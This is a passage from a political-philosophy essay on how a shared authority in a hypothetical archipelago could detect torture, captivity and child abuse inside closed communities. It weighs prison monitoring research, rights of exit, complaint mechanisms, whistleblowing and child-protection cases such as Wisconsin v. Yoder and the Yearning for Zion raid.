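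Visitors may talk to prisoners without witnesses, apart from a translator if they need one. They may also interview anyone else who might have useful information. No official may punish a person for what he tells the visitors, "whether true or false". If the rule protected only true statements, a governor could call a complaint a lie and punish the prisoner for it.

Interviewing several people in each place also helps to protect prisoners. In 2025, members of the Subcommittee spoke to more than 900 people in over 100 places, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). That is roughly nine people per place, so a guard who later heard of a complaint would often have several people to suspect.

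The visitors have little power to punish. They send their findings to the government in confidence and normally publish them only if the government asks. By the end of 2025 the Subcommittee had presented 95 reports, of which 58 were public. If a government refuses to cooperate or to act on the recommendations, the UN Committee against Torture can publish the report or criticise the government publicly. A shared authority would probably want more power, but confidentiality is useful because a government has less reason to obstruct a visit if it expects advice rather than prosecution.

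### Does monitoring reduce torture?

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley tried to measure this in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016). The Association for the Prevention of Torture, a Geneva organisation that promotes such visits, commissioned the research but let them choose the methods and countries. They worked with local researchers to study 16 countries, including Norway, Turkey, India and Ethiopia, from 1985 to 2014. They rated more than sixty preventive measures in four groups, covering detention, prosecution, monitoring and complaints, and rated the law separately from what officials did.

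Carver and Handley also gave each country a torture score for each year. As Petersen explains, a country received up to three points for how often torture occurred, another point if it occurred throughout the country, and another if it was especially severe. They distrusted earlier scales, which relied heavily on published reports of abuse. One of those scales made torture look much more common in the United Kingdom than in Ethiopia, probably because British cases were easier to discover. A shared authority could make the same mistake if it simply counted known cases, since the communities that admitted the most observers might look the worst.

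*Yes, Torture Prevention Works* (2016), a summary of Carver and Handley's study by its sponsor, the Association for the Prevention of Torture, reports that the strongest results concerned the first hours and days after an arrest. Torture was less common where police held people only in official places, told their families promptly, and let them see a lawyer and an independent doctor. Prosecuting torturers had the next strongest association with less torture, followed by monitoring. Monitoring seemed to work best where visitors could arrive unannounced and interview prisoners in private, and where nobody threatened or punished the visitors for doing so. Visits by international bodies were only moderately associated with less torture, which Carver and Handley attributed to how rarely those bodies are in a country.

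The case for monitoring is weaker than the summary's title suggests. The summary presents the main results as holding regardless of a country's politics, but according to Petersen, good detention practice was the only one of the groups that remained almost consistently significant once Carver and Handley controlled for democracy, conflict, economic development and population. A country that lets inspectors into its prisons may also be becoming less violent for other reasons.

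Petersen thinks it is misleading to rank the measures because they depend on one another. A guard may call a lawyer promptly because he expects an inspector to check the records. A statistical analysis would attribute the benefit to the lawyer and understate the inspector's contribution. He also warns that badly run prevention can make an abusive prison look respectable. The data provide little evidence about the Optional Protocol itself, since only the United Kingdom and Georgia had a working national mechanism during part of the period. The study also left out closed health-care settings, which resemble a family home more than a police station does.

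Complaint bodies such as ombudsmen had no measurable effect on torture unless they could compel evidence, investigate thoroughly and refer cases to prosecutors. Carver and Handley (2020), in *Evaluating national preventive mechanisms*, therefore criticise the UN human rights office for proposing to measure progress by the share of complaints that governments answer effectively. But they acknowledge on International Law Observer that a complaint body that does not deter torturers can still help the person who complains.

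The result also depends on who receives the complaint. Of the prosecution practices, the one most strongly associated with less torture was that victims' complaints reached the prosecuting authorities. This fits the earlier inequality, *p* × *F* > *G*. An office that can only write to the farmer raises the chance *p* that someone finds out what he has done, but leaves the penalty *F* close to zero.

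Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Petersen estimates that the research took at least thirty years of work in total, and doubts that anyone else could find the time and money for something similar. The visits are also underfunded. The Subcommittee planned eight for 2025 and made four, and at four a year it would need 24 years to visit all 96 states once. The CPT, a separate European committee, made 20 visits totalling 201 days in 2024. National inspectorates can visit much more often. Five states gained one in 2025, but the Subcommittee complains that many others are making no effort to create one.

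### Why a farmhouse is harder to visit than a prison

The law on detention visits covers more than prisons. In *General comment No. 1 (2024) on article 4 of the Optional Protocol* (2024), the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture claims access to any place, public or private, that people are not free to leave, if the state ordered or tolerated the confinement or could be expected to regulate it. It cites one UN expert who counts private residences among the possible places and another who includes older people under the legal guardianship of relatives. The niece's outbuilding might therefore qualify if the elders knew about it and did nothing.

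Many governments resist this broad reading, using legislation or everyday practice to limit which facilities inspectors may visit, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Detained or Not Detained*. Inspectors have still reached some closed places that the state does not run. Scoop's *Mexico* (2026) reports that the Subcommittee, on a visit to Mexico in January 2026, found coercive practices in inadequately regulated private drug rehabilitation centres.

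A rehabilitation centre still has an address and a manager. States must tell the Subcommittee how many places of detention they have and where they are, but no government keeps a list of outbuildings where girls are confined. Inspectors can also compare a prison's registers, medical notes and staff rotas with what prisoners say. A family keeps few records of what it does to its members, and everyone who could contradict the farmer lives with him.

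Private interviews protect people less well in a home. If an inspector talks to the niece alone and the authority acts the next day, the farmer will know who told. Surprise visits are also harder. Inspectors can arrive at a city police station without warning, but on Tern Island the whole village will hear that strangers have come off the ferry, and the farmer may have an hour to move the girl into a bedroom and tell her what to say.

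Removing an abuser can also do more harm in a home than in a prison. A prison can suspend a guard and replace him by the evening. If the authority removes the farmer, the niece may lose her home and the rest of the household its income, and she may keep quiet to prevent that. Also, no one is held captive in most homes. The state has little claim to privacy in its cells, but a family that has done nothing wrong has a good reason to keep inspectors out of its bedrooms.

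Some places in a community hold people who cannot leave, such as a boarding school that locks its doors at night, a punishment room in a monastery or a closed infirmary. The authority could require communities to declare these places and could visit them without notice, while leaving ordinary homes alone. This would protect many insiders with a modest loss of privacy, but it would miss abuse in undeclared places, such as a farmer's outbuilding.

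### Should the floor cover only what leaves a trace?

A defender of community autonomy could propose narrowing the rule instead of improving the search. The harm floor would forbid only killing, captivity and grave injury, and the authority would look for deaths, disappearances and serious hospital cases. The authority would not need to know how islanders pray or punish their children, and it would avoid most arguments about definitions, because the elders could hardly dispute whether someone had died.

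The authority could check much of this with the same bookkeeping that inspectors use for plutonium. Suppose Tern Island begins the year with 3,000 people, and then records 35 births, 10 arrivals, 25 deaths and 20 departures. It should end the year with

3,000 + 35 + 10 − 25 − 20 = 3,000.

A careful count of three thousand people should have almost no error, unlike a measurement of plutonium. If only 2,999 turn up, the authority can ask about the missing person. An outside doctor could examine all 25 bodies, and the island's clinic could report unexplained serious injuries without sending anyone else's medical records.

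Captivity is harder to detect, because a captive still counts as present. The authority could ask everyone over the age of twelve to spend five minutes alone with an outsider once a year. If that came to 2,400 islanders, the interviews would take 200 hours. Since everyone would attend, the niece would not stand out by talking to a stranger, and nobody would have to enter the farmhouse. The interviews would still be a form of surveillance, and they could fail if the farmer frightened her into silence beforehand or locked her up after the interviewers had left.

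A more serious problem with the narrow floor is that it would permit some of the worst things people do to each other, including torture by sleep deprivation and sexual abuse that causes no lasting injury. Abusers would also know which methods would go unpunished, and Petersen's observation about plastic bags suggests that some would switch to them. A change of method isn't always a sign of failure, though. Carver and Handley found that police in Turkey turned to less severe methods before torture became less frequent.

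A compromise is to keep the prohibition broad and narrow only the routine checks. The floor would still forbid torture that leaves no marks, and a court could punish it on good evidence, but officials could not search homes for it without a specific reason. This would protect privacy, but more abuse would go undetected, mostly of victims whose injuries don't show. If the farmer left the door unlocked and instead kept his niece awake for days at a time, the register would list her as alive and the clinic would have nothing to report. The authority probably wouldn't find out unless she or someone who had seen her spoke up.

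## Can rights to leave and to complain replace monitoring?

People who live in a community know more about it than any inspector, and they can act on that knowledge by leaving or telling someone outside. If everyone mistreated by their community did either, the shared authority could enforce the harm floor without watching anybody's home, and premise 4 would be false. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much a right to leave can protect people, mostly in discussions of religious and ethnic minorities.

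### The case for exit

Kukathas builds his free society on freedom of association. Norton points out that this freedom is useful even to people who don't care about freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs with others, however they came to hold those beliefs. In *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, Fagan (2006) quotes Kukathas as calling the right to leave a person's "only fundamental right", with all other rights either deriving from it or coming from the community.

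Checking only that members are free to leave would save the shared authority a lot of work. It would need to know what happens when a monk tries to leave a monastery, but it would not have to learn how the monks live and choose a standard for judging whether they are treated justly. The monks would judge everything else themselves, with better information than an inspector could get. Kukathas (2001), in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, adds that a community's leaders have legitimate power over members only while the members acquiesce, which means not rejecting the community's ways, even if they are unenthusiastic. He would not subsidize any community to help it survive, so one that loses its members' loyalty will wither.

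In the same lecture he says that culture doesn't excuse anything the law treats as a crime, which sounds close to a harm floor. His essay on the Federation of Liberty, published the same year, is much more permissive. The Federation condemns all violence, but Kukathas (2001) lets outsiders use force only in self-defence, so nobody polices violence within a community. If the farmer's niece escaped from Tern Island, no one would have to send her back. If she got a letter out, she could appoint an agent to rescue her, because the agent would be acting in her defence. But people who only suspect that someone is captive have no right to inspect premises or records. Kukathas accepts that slavery could survive in such a society.

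Kukathas prefers it to the alternative, which he calls the Union of Liberty. The Union would stop violence inside every community, which would require a single official definition of liberty and a court with the final say over it. He expects the most powerful groups to capture the court. He notes that even the American constitution, which he considers the most libertarian the world has known, allowed slavery. That history also supports the case for central enforcement, because ending slavery in the United States took a central government's army and a constitutional amendment.

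A shared authority with a harm floor would act like the Union on a few matters, such as torture and captivity, and like the Federation on the rest, though Kukathas sees no third possibility besides those two. He could reply that whoever defines torture can widen the definition. This is a serious danger, and one safeguard is to keep the authority's job small. In *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, the blogger unifixion argues that the IAEA has kept its credibility by sticking to nuclear matters, and would lose it if activists used the agency to promote feminism in Iran. Unifixion sees protecting exit as another task for a body that does little else.

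### Okin's reply

In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected to the argument for exit because the members who most need to leave are often the least able to. A community that treats women badly may also give girls less schooling, marry them off young and teach them that obedience is their duty. Each practice gives women a reason to leave but makes leaving harder, while the men who run the community could leave easily and have little reason to.

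Cannold, in *Multiculturalism and Feminism*, retells Okin's example of a seventeen-year-old girl whose parents had arranged a marriage that would stop her from finishing school. The girl said the decision had wrecked her plans and left her "tormented". But when a teacher suggested that she might resist, she bristled and said that her religion required her to put her parents first. Nobody had locked her in, but Okin concluded that a liberal state should ask whether members have "realistic" rights of exit, which is a much more demanding test than whether they are physically able to leave.

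Kukathas answered an earlier version of this objection in his lecture on feminism. He grants that elites usually dominate their groups, that many people acquiesce because their upbringing taught them to, and that families bully daughters into marriage. He denies that a stronger state is the remedy, because elites who can capture a small community are also better placed than its weaker members to capture a central government. He gives the example of Australia, where officials took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes, often with good intentions but with terrible results. He also thinks that if the state dismisses a woman's stated wishes as the product of conditioning, it takes away the little say she has.

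The Australian case is good evidence that an authority with power over families can do enormous harm, but it doesn't show that every such power is worse than none. The officials were trying to change a whole people's way of life, whereas the rule against captivity would only let an authority open the farmer's outbuilding.

Kukathas does allow some outside help. He thinks British courts are right to annul a forced marriage when the bride appeals to them. Okin objected that this tells parents they may force a daughter to marry if they can get away with it. Annulment alone takes back what the parents gained but doesn't punish them, so, like an inspection with no penalty, it does little to deter them. It still helps a bride who reaches the court.

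### A woman who wanted to stay

Leaving is also a poor remedy for someone who objects to a single rule and otherwise likes where she lives. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man. A 1939 tribal rule allowed the children of men who married outsiders to be members, but not the children of women who did so. Her children grew up on the reservation but could not vote in tribal elections and had no right to stay in the family home if she died. She sued under a federal law that guaranteed equal protection to people under tribal government.

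In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear Julia Martinez's claim that her tribe's membership rules discriminated against women. She had sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act, which let people challenge a tribe in federal court only through habeas corpus, a petition to review whether a detention is lawful. The result resembles a very narrow harm floor, because federal courts could free someone the tribe had unlawfully imprisoned but could not use the Act to review its decisions about membership.

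The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar discusses the Martinez case in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001). She objects to making women choose between their rights and their culture, and proposes dividing authority over each area of life so that neither the community nor the state has a monopoly. In family law, for instance, a religious community might decide who counts as married while the state decides how a divorcing couple divides its property. If one authority treats a member badly, she can turn to the other at fixed points without leaving the community. Shachar hopes that the threat of losing jurisdiction will push both to treat people better. In the Martinez case, the tribe might have gone on deciding membership while a federal court protected the children's home and inheritance.

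This needs very little observation, because the member herself brings the dispute to the outside court. But somebody has to decide where one jurisdiction ends and the other begins, and Kukathas's worry about a final court applies to whoever does that. His theory is also harsh for Martinez herself. She may leave, and others may leave with her, but the tribe owes her children nothing if it does not regard them as members. I find no reason in his account why losing members should lead the tribe to change the rule rather than shrink.

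### What leaving takes

In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience, but they think people need the means to leave as well as a right not to be stopped at the border. An adult needs at least five things to be able to leave.

A member can use her right to leave only if she knows that there is somewhere else to go and that she may go there. Kukathas's Federation doesn't guarantee that she will know this. Its libertarians may broadcast to people in closed communities, but the leaders of those communities may jam the signal.

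A member who wants to leave a community needs money. A Hutterite colony in Manitoba, which held all property in common, expelled several men for joining another church. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), which Leslie Green's *Rights of Exit* (2009) discusses, the Supreme Court of Canada refused them a share of the property, although they had worked there for years. The courts had a reason to refuse, because a rule that let every leaver take a share might ruin a commune, but the men had to start again with almost nothing.

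A member who wants to leave needs another community that will accept her. If every community can choose its members, they might all turn her down. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes how private groups could maintain an apartheid-like order by shunning a black family and any white neighbour who refused to shun them. Everyone would be using an ordinary freedom to choose their company, but some people would still be unable to escape the group's power.

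A parent needs to know that she will not lose her children if she leaves. Chavie Weisberger, a Hasidic mother in New York, divorced under an agreement to raise her three children in the Hasidic way. After she came out as a lesbian and stopped following many of the religious rules, a judge gave custody to the father. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2017 because the agreement could not compel her to live religiously herself. A mother on Tern Island would need a court independent of the church, and would need to know before she left how it decides such cases.

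Finally, she needs to be safe from reprisals against herself and the relatives she leaves behind. The harm floor already forbids violence, but shunning is a harder case because it consists of people declining to eat or talk with someone. It can hurt her badly, yet an authority that banned it would have to police family meals and conversations.

An authority can provide all five to some degree and people may still be unable to leave. *Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas, 2012) opens with a letter that Raden Adjeng Kartini wrote in Java in 1899. She felt she could break with the old traditions if she did not love her parents. No authority could remove that tie, and none should want to. Because such ties can keep people in a community, the fact that someone stays is weak evidence that she is well treated.

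### The Amish and the Haredim

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, give their children an unusually clear choice about whether to join. They become full members through baptism, usually at around twenty. Those who leave before baptism can generally keep seeing their families, but the church may shun those who leave afterwards. Researchers at Elizabethtown College estimate that about 85 per cent of Amish children join. Most of those who leave do so before baptism, when leaving is less likely to separate them from their families.

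The right to leave seems to work fairly well for the 15 per cent who go, which is a lot of people. The other 85 per cent are harder to interpret. Many surely want to stay with the families and farms they love. But most finish school at about fourteen, and a young man with an eighth-grade education and no outside friends might stay in a church he disliked. Stricter Amish churches also tend to keep more of their children than relaxed ones do. This may be because they inspire more devotion or because they leave children less prepared for life elsewhere, and we cannot tell which from the figures.

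Leaving is often harder for the Haredim, or strictly Orthodox Jews. Many Haredi boys in Israel study little mathematics or English after their early teens, so leavers may need years of basic education before they can get a well-paid job. Couples often marry young and have several children, which makes custody a common problem. Estimates of how many people leave vary considerably depending on who counts as Haredi. Charities such as Hillel in Israel and Footsteps in New York help leavers with housing, study and legal problems. The existence of these charities suggests that the legal right to leave, which both countries provide, was not enough.

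Neither group closely resembles Tern Island, because both live inside large countries. An Amish teenager can walk to a town where nobody is Amish, and the police will not take him home if he is an adult. On an island, the only way out may be a ferry whose captain belongs to the church.

### An embassy on the island

Alexander's Slate Star Codex post gives the most concrete design for an exit right. Anyone who wants to leave can ask for a ticket at the nearest UniGov embassy. UniGov pays for it and flies her out the next day. Communities may restrict immigration, but the capital, which UniGov runs as a neutral place to live, admits anyone. People who can gather enough support may found a new community, and UniGov provides the ship. Everyone on the other islands learns where the embassy is in the compulsory class.

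This gives people who want to leave knowledge, a destination and a way to get there, but less help with money. One of Alexander's own rules would make the money problem worse. He worries that people will enjoy an expensive upbringing in a high-tax community and then leave to avoid paying for the next generation, so UniGov charges them higher taxes in their new homes. He recognises that this could make a woman subsidise the community that oppressed her, and suggests sending the money to UniGov instead, but she would still be poorer. To protect the right to leave, UniGov would do better to exempt people who left with little and give them a grant.

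About twenty people leave Tern Island each year. A $10,000 grant to each would cost $200,000, less than half the price of giving the whole population Bostrom's freedom tags. The embassy should share a building with something everyone uses, such as the clinic or the post office, because if it stood alone on the quay, the whole village would know who had gone in.

The embassy would also produce information without observing how anyone lives. Suppose people leave independently at an average rate of twenty a year. The chance of a year with no departures at all is then

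e⁻²⁰ ≈ 2 in a billion.

If departures suddenly stopped, the authority would have strong reason to ask why. But it could learn almost nothing from the number of departures about whether one person was being held captive, because nineteen departures would be normal.

An embassy alone would not help the farmer's niece, who cannot walk to the clinic, but it would help the cousin who is thinking of leaving next year. If the cousin knows about the outbuilding, she can mention it once she is safe. People who have left are probably a closed community's best witnesses, because they know the place well and the elders have less power over them.

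### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes between looking for violations and waiting to hear about them as ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what an agency does in the hope of finding violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that help citizens and interest groups notice violations and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred alarms, which take less effort on its part and direct its attention to what voters mind. Before then, many scholars had thought Congress was neglecting its duty because it patrolled so little.

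Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list three things that make such alarms work: access to information, standing to challenge a decision in court, and help with acting collectively. On Tern Island, the islanders would need a short, clear account of what the harm floor forbids. A victim would need to be able to start a case without the elders' permission, and she would need someone to help her, such as an organisation of former islanders.

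The comparison with Congress has limits. A farmers' lobby that complains to Congress has lawyers, money and no fear of violence from the agency. The people who complain most effectively are often already fairly powerful, and an authority that relied on complaints might conclude that communities with silent victims had no problems. Congress still holds many hearings that no complaint prompted. Complaints also have to reach a body that can act on them. Research on prisons found that complaint bodies without real powers had no measurable effect on torture.

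Relying on complaints can also reduce privacy. East Germany's secret police had about 189,000 unofficial informers in 1989, in a country of some 16 million, and their reporting was itself a form of surveillance. The shared authority should therefore listen to people who come forward, but it should not recruit neighbours to watch one another or pay them by the report. It would also need to punish deliberate lies, but it should require strong proof that a person lied, or victims who lack evidence will be afraid to speak.

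### How often do victims report?

Suppose a victim who is able to report does so after 2 per cent of incidents. That sounds hopeless, but abuse is often repeated. After 50 incidents, the chance that she has reported at least once is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

Now suppose only 30 per cent of victims can report at all, because the others have no phone, no privacy or no idea whom to tell. The overall chance of discovery falls to 0.30 × 64 per cent, or about 19 per cent, and it cannot rise above 30 per cent however many incidents occur.

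It therefore helps more to reach people who cannot report than to encourage those who can:

| Share of victims able to report | Chance that an able victim reports each incident | Chance of discovery after 50 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 19% |
| 30% | 4% | 26% |
| 60% | 2% | 38% |
| 90% | 2% | 57% |

Surveys suggest that the first row is not too pessimistic. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 42,000 women for *Violence against women* (2014). Of those who had experienced violence from a partner, 14 per cent had reported the most serious incident to the police. About a third had contacted the police or another organisation, such as a hospital or a shelter. In the United States, the National Crime Victimization Survey estimated that victims or others reported about 42 per cent of violent crimes to the police in 2022, but only about 21 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults.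 The figure for rape and sexual assault varies from year to year because few people in the sample disclose either.

Reporting rates in a closed community are probably lower. Both surveys leave out people who cannot talk to an interviewer, such as anyone a relative keeps locked up. Most of the women in the European survey also lived near a police station whose officers were not related to them.

The prospect of a complaint would not deter the farmer, even though the 19 per cent chance of discovery is nearly twice the one in ten that would. The 19 per cent is an average over all victims, and the farmer knows a good deal about his own. He has locked his niece in, so he faces almost no chance of discovery. If she could reach a phone, the chance would be 64 per cent and he might well stop. Abusers can also respond to complaint procedures by cutting victims off from them, so a community with good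 procedures might see more isolation of the victims who remain.

Other witnesses make this harder for the farmer. If three neighbours each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting each incident, the chance that at least one would report within 50 incidents would be about 53 per cent, even if the niece could tell no one. Adding these neighbours to the example would raise the overall chance of discovery from 19 to 62 per cent. But the neighbours probably wouldn't act independently. They all believe that the niece is unwell, and they belong to the same church, so if one keeps quiet the others probably will too. The authority might do better with witnesses who have different loyalties, such as a visiting nurse or the ferry crew.

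Complaints also come late. If a victim who is able to complain has a 2 per cent chance of reporting each incident, the first report comes after about 50 incidents on average, or roughly a year of weekly abuse. Visiting a random fifth of homes would be slower for most victims and would disturb 150 households a year. Complaints and exit can therefore replace most routine monitoring of homes for adults who can speak to an outsider. Adults who have been cut off from outsiders still need a check that doesn't wait for them to act, such as the short private interview, and small children need a different kind of protection.

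### Reporting a forbidden laboratory

Banned technologies have no victims to complain until it is too late, but the people who build them can report them. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, wanted a treaty against nuclear weapons to rely partly on "societal verification". Every country would pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international body, and would protect those who did. Scientists and technicians would be especially important because they could recognise forbidden work.

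Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from 1976 to 1985, showed how much one worker can reveal. American scientists had visited the site several times in the 1960s, but their hosts hid the underground plant that separated plutonium. Vanunu secretly took about sixty photographs there and gave them to *The Sunday Times*, which published his account in October 1986. Experts who studied the material concluded that Israel probably had at least a hundred warheads, far more than most outsiders had thought.

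The case also shows why Rotblat wanted legal protection. Before the article appeared, an Israeli agent lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where others drugged him and took him to Israel. He spent eighteen years in prison, more than eleven of them in solitary confinement. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had not exposed a breach of it, and no inspectors followed up on his disclosures. In an archipelago, the shared authority could offer a whistleblower what Vanunu lacked, including an embassy to flee to, a new home in the capital and an official with a duty to investigate.

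Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each person who knows about a secret has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody reports it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

where *n* is the number who know. For 500 people this is over 99 per cent, for 50 it is about 39 per cent, and for the two technicians on Tern Island it is 2 per cent. Even that may be too high, since people who plan a massacre together have chosen each other for their loyalty. Military programmes choose their staff for loyalty too, so 500 employees may be less likely to produce a Vanunu than the formula suggests.

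The authority could raise *n*, for example by requiring every declared laboratory that handles dangerous viruses to employ someone from another island. If that colleague had an even chance of noticing a forbidden project and reporting it, the chance of discovery would rise from 2 per cent to about 51 per cent. The islanders would have to accept one stranger in the laboratory, but not in other parts of their lives, such as the church. The technicians could still do the forbidden work in a barn after the colleague had gone home.

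## How can children and others unable to complain be protected?

Rights to leave and to complain protect people who understand what is happening to them and can tell somebody. Small children cannot, and neither can some adults with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia. Suppose a couple on Tern Island beat their four-year-old son with a rod most days because they believe God requires it, and a man next door ties his mother to a chair because she has dementia and wanders off at night.

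The boy never agreed to the church's rules and could not board the ferry alone. He may not see anything to complain about, since every child he knows is punished with the rod. The old woman agreed to the rules sixty years ago, but she can no longer say whether she accepts the chair, and if she complained to a nurse, her son would say it was the illness. Kukathas holds that a community's leaders have legitimate power for as long as members acquiesce, but a four-year-old goes along with whoever feeds him. Somebody else has to notice what is happening to the boy and the old woman, because the people who see them most are the ones doing it.

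### A right to an open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, while others, such as the free exercise of religion, belong only to people who can make their own choices. As Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Feinberg thinks these adult rights are held in trust for a child until she grows up, and that other people can violate them in advance. A two-month-old baby cannot yet use her right to walk down the pavement, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated it. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) adds that the trustee must guard these rights against both parents and the children themselves.

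Protecting the boy on Tern Island doesn't require Feinberg's theory, because he already has a right not to be beaten. The theory matters more for schooling, where nobody is injured but a child may grow up unable to live anywhere else.

Millum doubts that the idea can settle such questions. In places Feinberg asks for "as many open opportunities as possible", which no parent could provide, since time a child spends learning the violin is time she can't spend learning Mandarin. A more moderate version would ask only for a reasonable range of skills and options, but Feinberg's argument gives no way of choosing them. Millum also argues that although others will have to respect the boy's choices when he is an adult, it doesn't follow that he has any autonomy for them to respect now. Millum's *No right to an open future* concludes that whatever is justified in such claims rests on children's interests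 or on other, less controversial rights.

An archipelago has already promised every adult a right to leave, so it can instead choose the skills a person needs to use that right. The person has to know that other communities exist, speak a language that people there understand, and read and count well enough to find work. This list is much shorter than Feinberg's "as many as possible", and it lets the islanders teach that the other communities are wicked.

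### The Amish and the high school

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), three fathers, two Old Order Amish and one Conservative Amish Mennonite, had stopped sending their children to school after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen. Wisconsin required attendance until sixteen, and a county court fined each father five dollars. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It thought one or two more years of school would add little to what the children learned on the farm, while an expert witness had testified that compulsory high school could destroy the Amish church.

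The ruling was narrow. The Court relied on the sect's three centuries of history and its record of supporting itself, and said that few other groups could make as strong a case. It also said the state may limit parents' power where their decisions endanger a child's health or safety. The ruling protected only religious objections, so the fathers would have lost if they had rejected modern life on philosophical grounds, as Thoreau did. A shared authority could hardly adopt that test, since it would favour Tern Island's church over a secular commune with the same school.

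Justice White agreed with the result because the children had already had eight years of schooling, and said he would have seen a refusal of all schooling very differently. He also noted that such exemptions require courts to examine religious practices closely, perhaps repeatedly, so the Amish had to accept a good deal of scrutiny to get theirs.

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, Justice Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children for their views. Only Frieda Yoder had testified, and she agreed with her father. Douglas wanted to hear from the other two, and pointed to a survey that found only 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin, few enough to ask them all. A girl whose upbringing has prepared her for one answer will usually give it, as Okin's example of the arranged marriage suggests. But asking takes little effort, and it might identify a child who wants a different life,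 such as becoming a pianist.

The Court's main argument on behalf of parents was that a state empowered to "save" children from them would largely decide the children's religion. Dietrich makes a related argument in *Liberalism, Neutrality, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* that mainstream society gives young people more options than the Amish do, but Amish life is not one of them. Someone who spends her teens in high school may lose the chance to become a contented Amish farmer. A state that tries to maximise options therefore cannot claim to be neutral and has to argue openly that choosing one's own life is better than inheriting it.

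This is a strong objection to compulsory high school. It is much weaker against teaching children to read, which the Amish wanted anyway for Bible study. It gives no support to the couple with the rod, because the boy's injuries are the same however sincere his parents are.

### What brought the authorities in

On 29 March 2008 a woman rang a hotline in Texas, said she was a sixteen-year-old named Sarah, and reported abuse at the Yearning for Zion ranch. The ranch belonged to a polygamous sect that had separated from the mainstream Mormon church. According to the Texas Supreme Court's *In re Texas Department of Family and Protective Services*, officials entered on the evening of 3 April, questioned people through the night, and took all 468 children without a court order. They never found Sarah, and the Texas Observer's *No Refuge* (2012) reports that the caller was a mentally ill woman in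 her thirties who had made false reports before.

The officials did find girls who looked underage and were pregnant or had babies. In late May the Texas Supreme Court let stand a ruling that sent the children home. At least 117 of the 126 children in that case were under thirteen. The court pointed out that a judge could have ordered suspected abusers out of their homes or kept families from leaving the area. Justice O'Neill and two colleagues thought the state had justified removing the girls who had reached puberty. Their view seems better on the evidence then available, because the danger was early marriage, which toddlers did not yet face.

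Documents and DNA tests later helped convict the men. Weber (2012) reports that all eleven defendants went to prison, that the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, received a life sentence, and that the affair cost Texas nearly $20 million. Ten of the eleven convictions were for sexually assaulting children, according to the Texas Tribune (2014).

The children's cases ended less clearly. The state ultimately counted 439 children among those it had taken, since some of the supposed girls turned out to be adults. It concluded that men had sexually abused 12 girls in "spiritual marriages" and that another 263 children had suffered neglect because their parents exposed them to the custom. It had removed about 36 other children for each girl it found had been sexually abused. The Texas Observer found that officials closed all but one of the custody cases within months and stopped monitoring the ranch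 in 2009. Caseworkers also recorded that some boys described sexual abuse, but the agency says it found no evidence to confirm this.

A later case shows how much can depend on luck. In 2022 someone in Arizona saw small fingers reaching through gaps in the doors of a moving trailer and called the police, who found three girls aged 11 to 14 inside. The driver, Samuel Bateman, led another polygamous sect. Billeaud and Kelety report in *Polygamous sect leader convicted of abuse charges after girls found in trailer* (2026) that he is serving fifty years for crimes that included coercing girls as young as nine into sex.

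The Twelve Tribes, a Christian sect with communities in two Bavarian villages, openly defended caning. Newspapers reported this in 2012, and youth officials visited both villages and invited the sect's spokesmen to a meeting, according to a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. In August 2013 a television reporter gave the authorities hidden-camera film of ten canings of children aged three to twelve. The family court opened an investigation only after receiving this evidence, and within five days it had heard six former members, according to the European Court's *Wetjen and Others v. Germany* (2018). Police then removed 40 children, according to Courthouse News.

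Four families lost their case at the European Court of Human Rights even though none of them appeared in the film. The Associated Press' *European court upholds German move to take kids from sect* (2018) reports that the judges accepted a risk of inhuman or degrading treatment, partly because the parents still thought caning acceptable. In Texas, by contrast, the state had tried to infer a danger to every child on the ranch from beliefs the whole community shared. The German approach is fairer because it looks at what particular parents intend to do to their children, but it also gives parents a reason to lie about their intentions.

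Lev Tahor, a small ultra-Orthodox Jewish group, has moved between Israel, the United States, Canada, Mexico and Guatemala, leaving several of those countries when officials took an interest in it. Gazeta's *As 160 crianças resgatadas da seita judaica Lev Tahor* reports that Guatemalan officials tried and failed to raid its compound in August 2024. In November four minors escaped and described what was happening inside, and in December the authorities took 160 children from the compound. One former member says the group made him marry a twelve-year-old when he was thirteen, according to Prensa Libre's *La única opción era obedecer*. By March 2026 officials had placed 203 children with relatives, many of them abroad. That September a Guatemalan court approved one member's extradition to Mexico on a trafficking charge, as Prensa Libre's *Tribunal declara procedente extradición de integrante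 de Lev Tahor solicitado por México* (2026) reports. By then the group had been in Guatemala for more than a decade. An archipelago might protect children better, because every island would answer to the same authority and investigators would not have to start over when a group moved.

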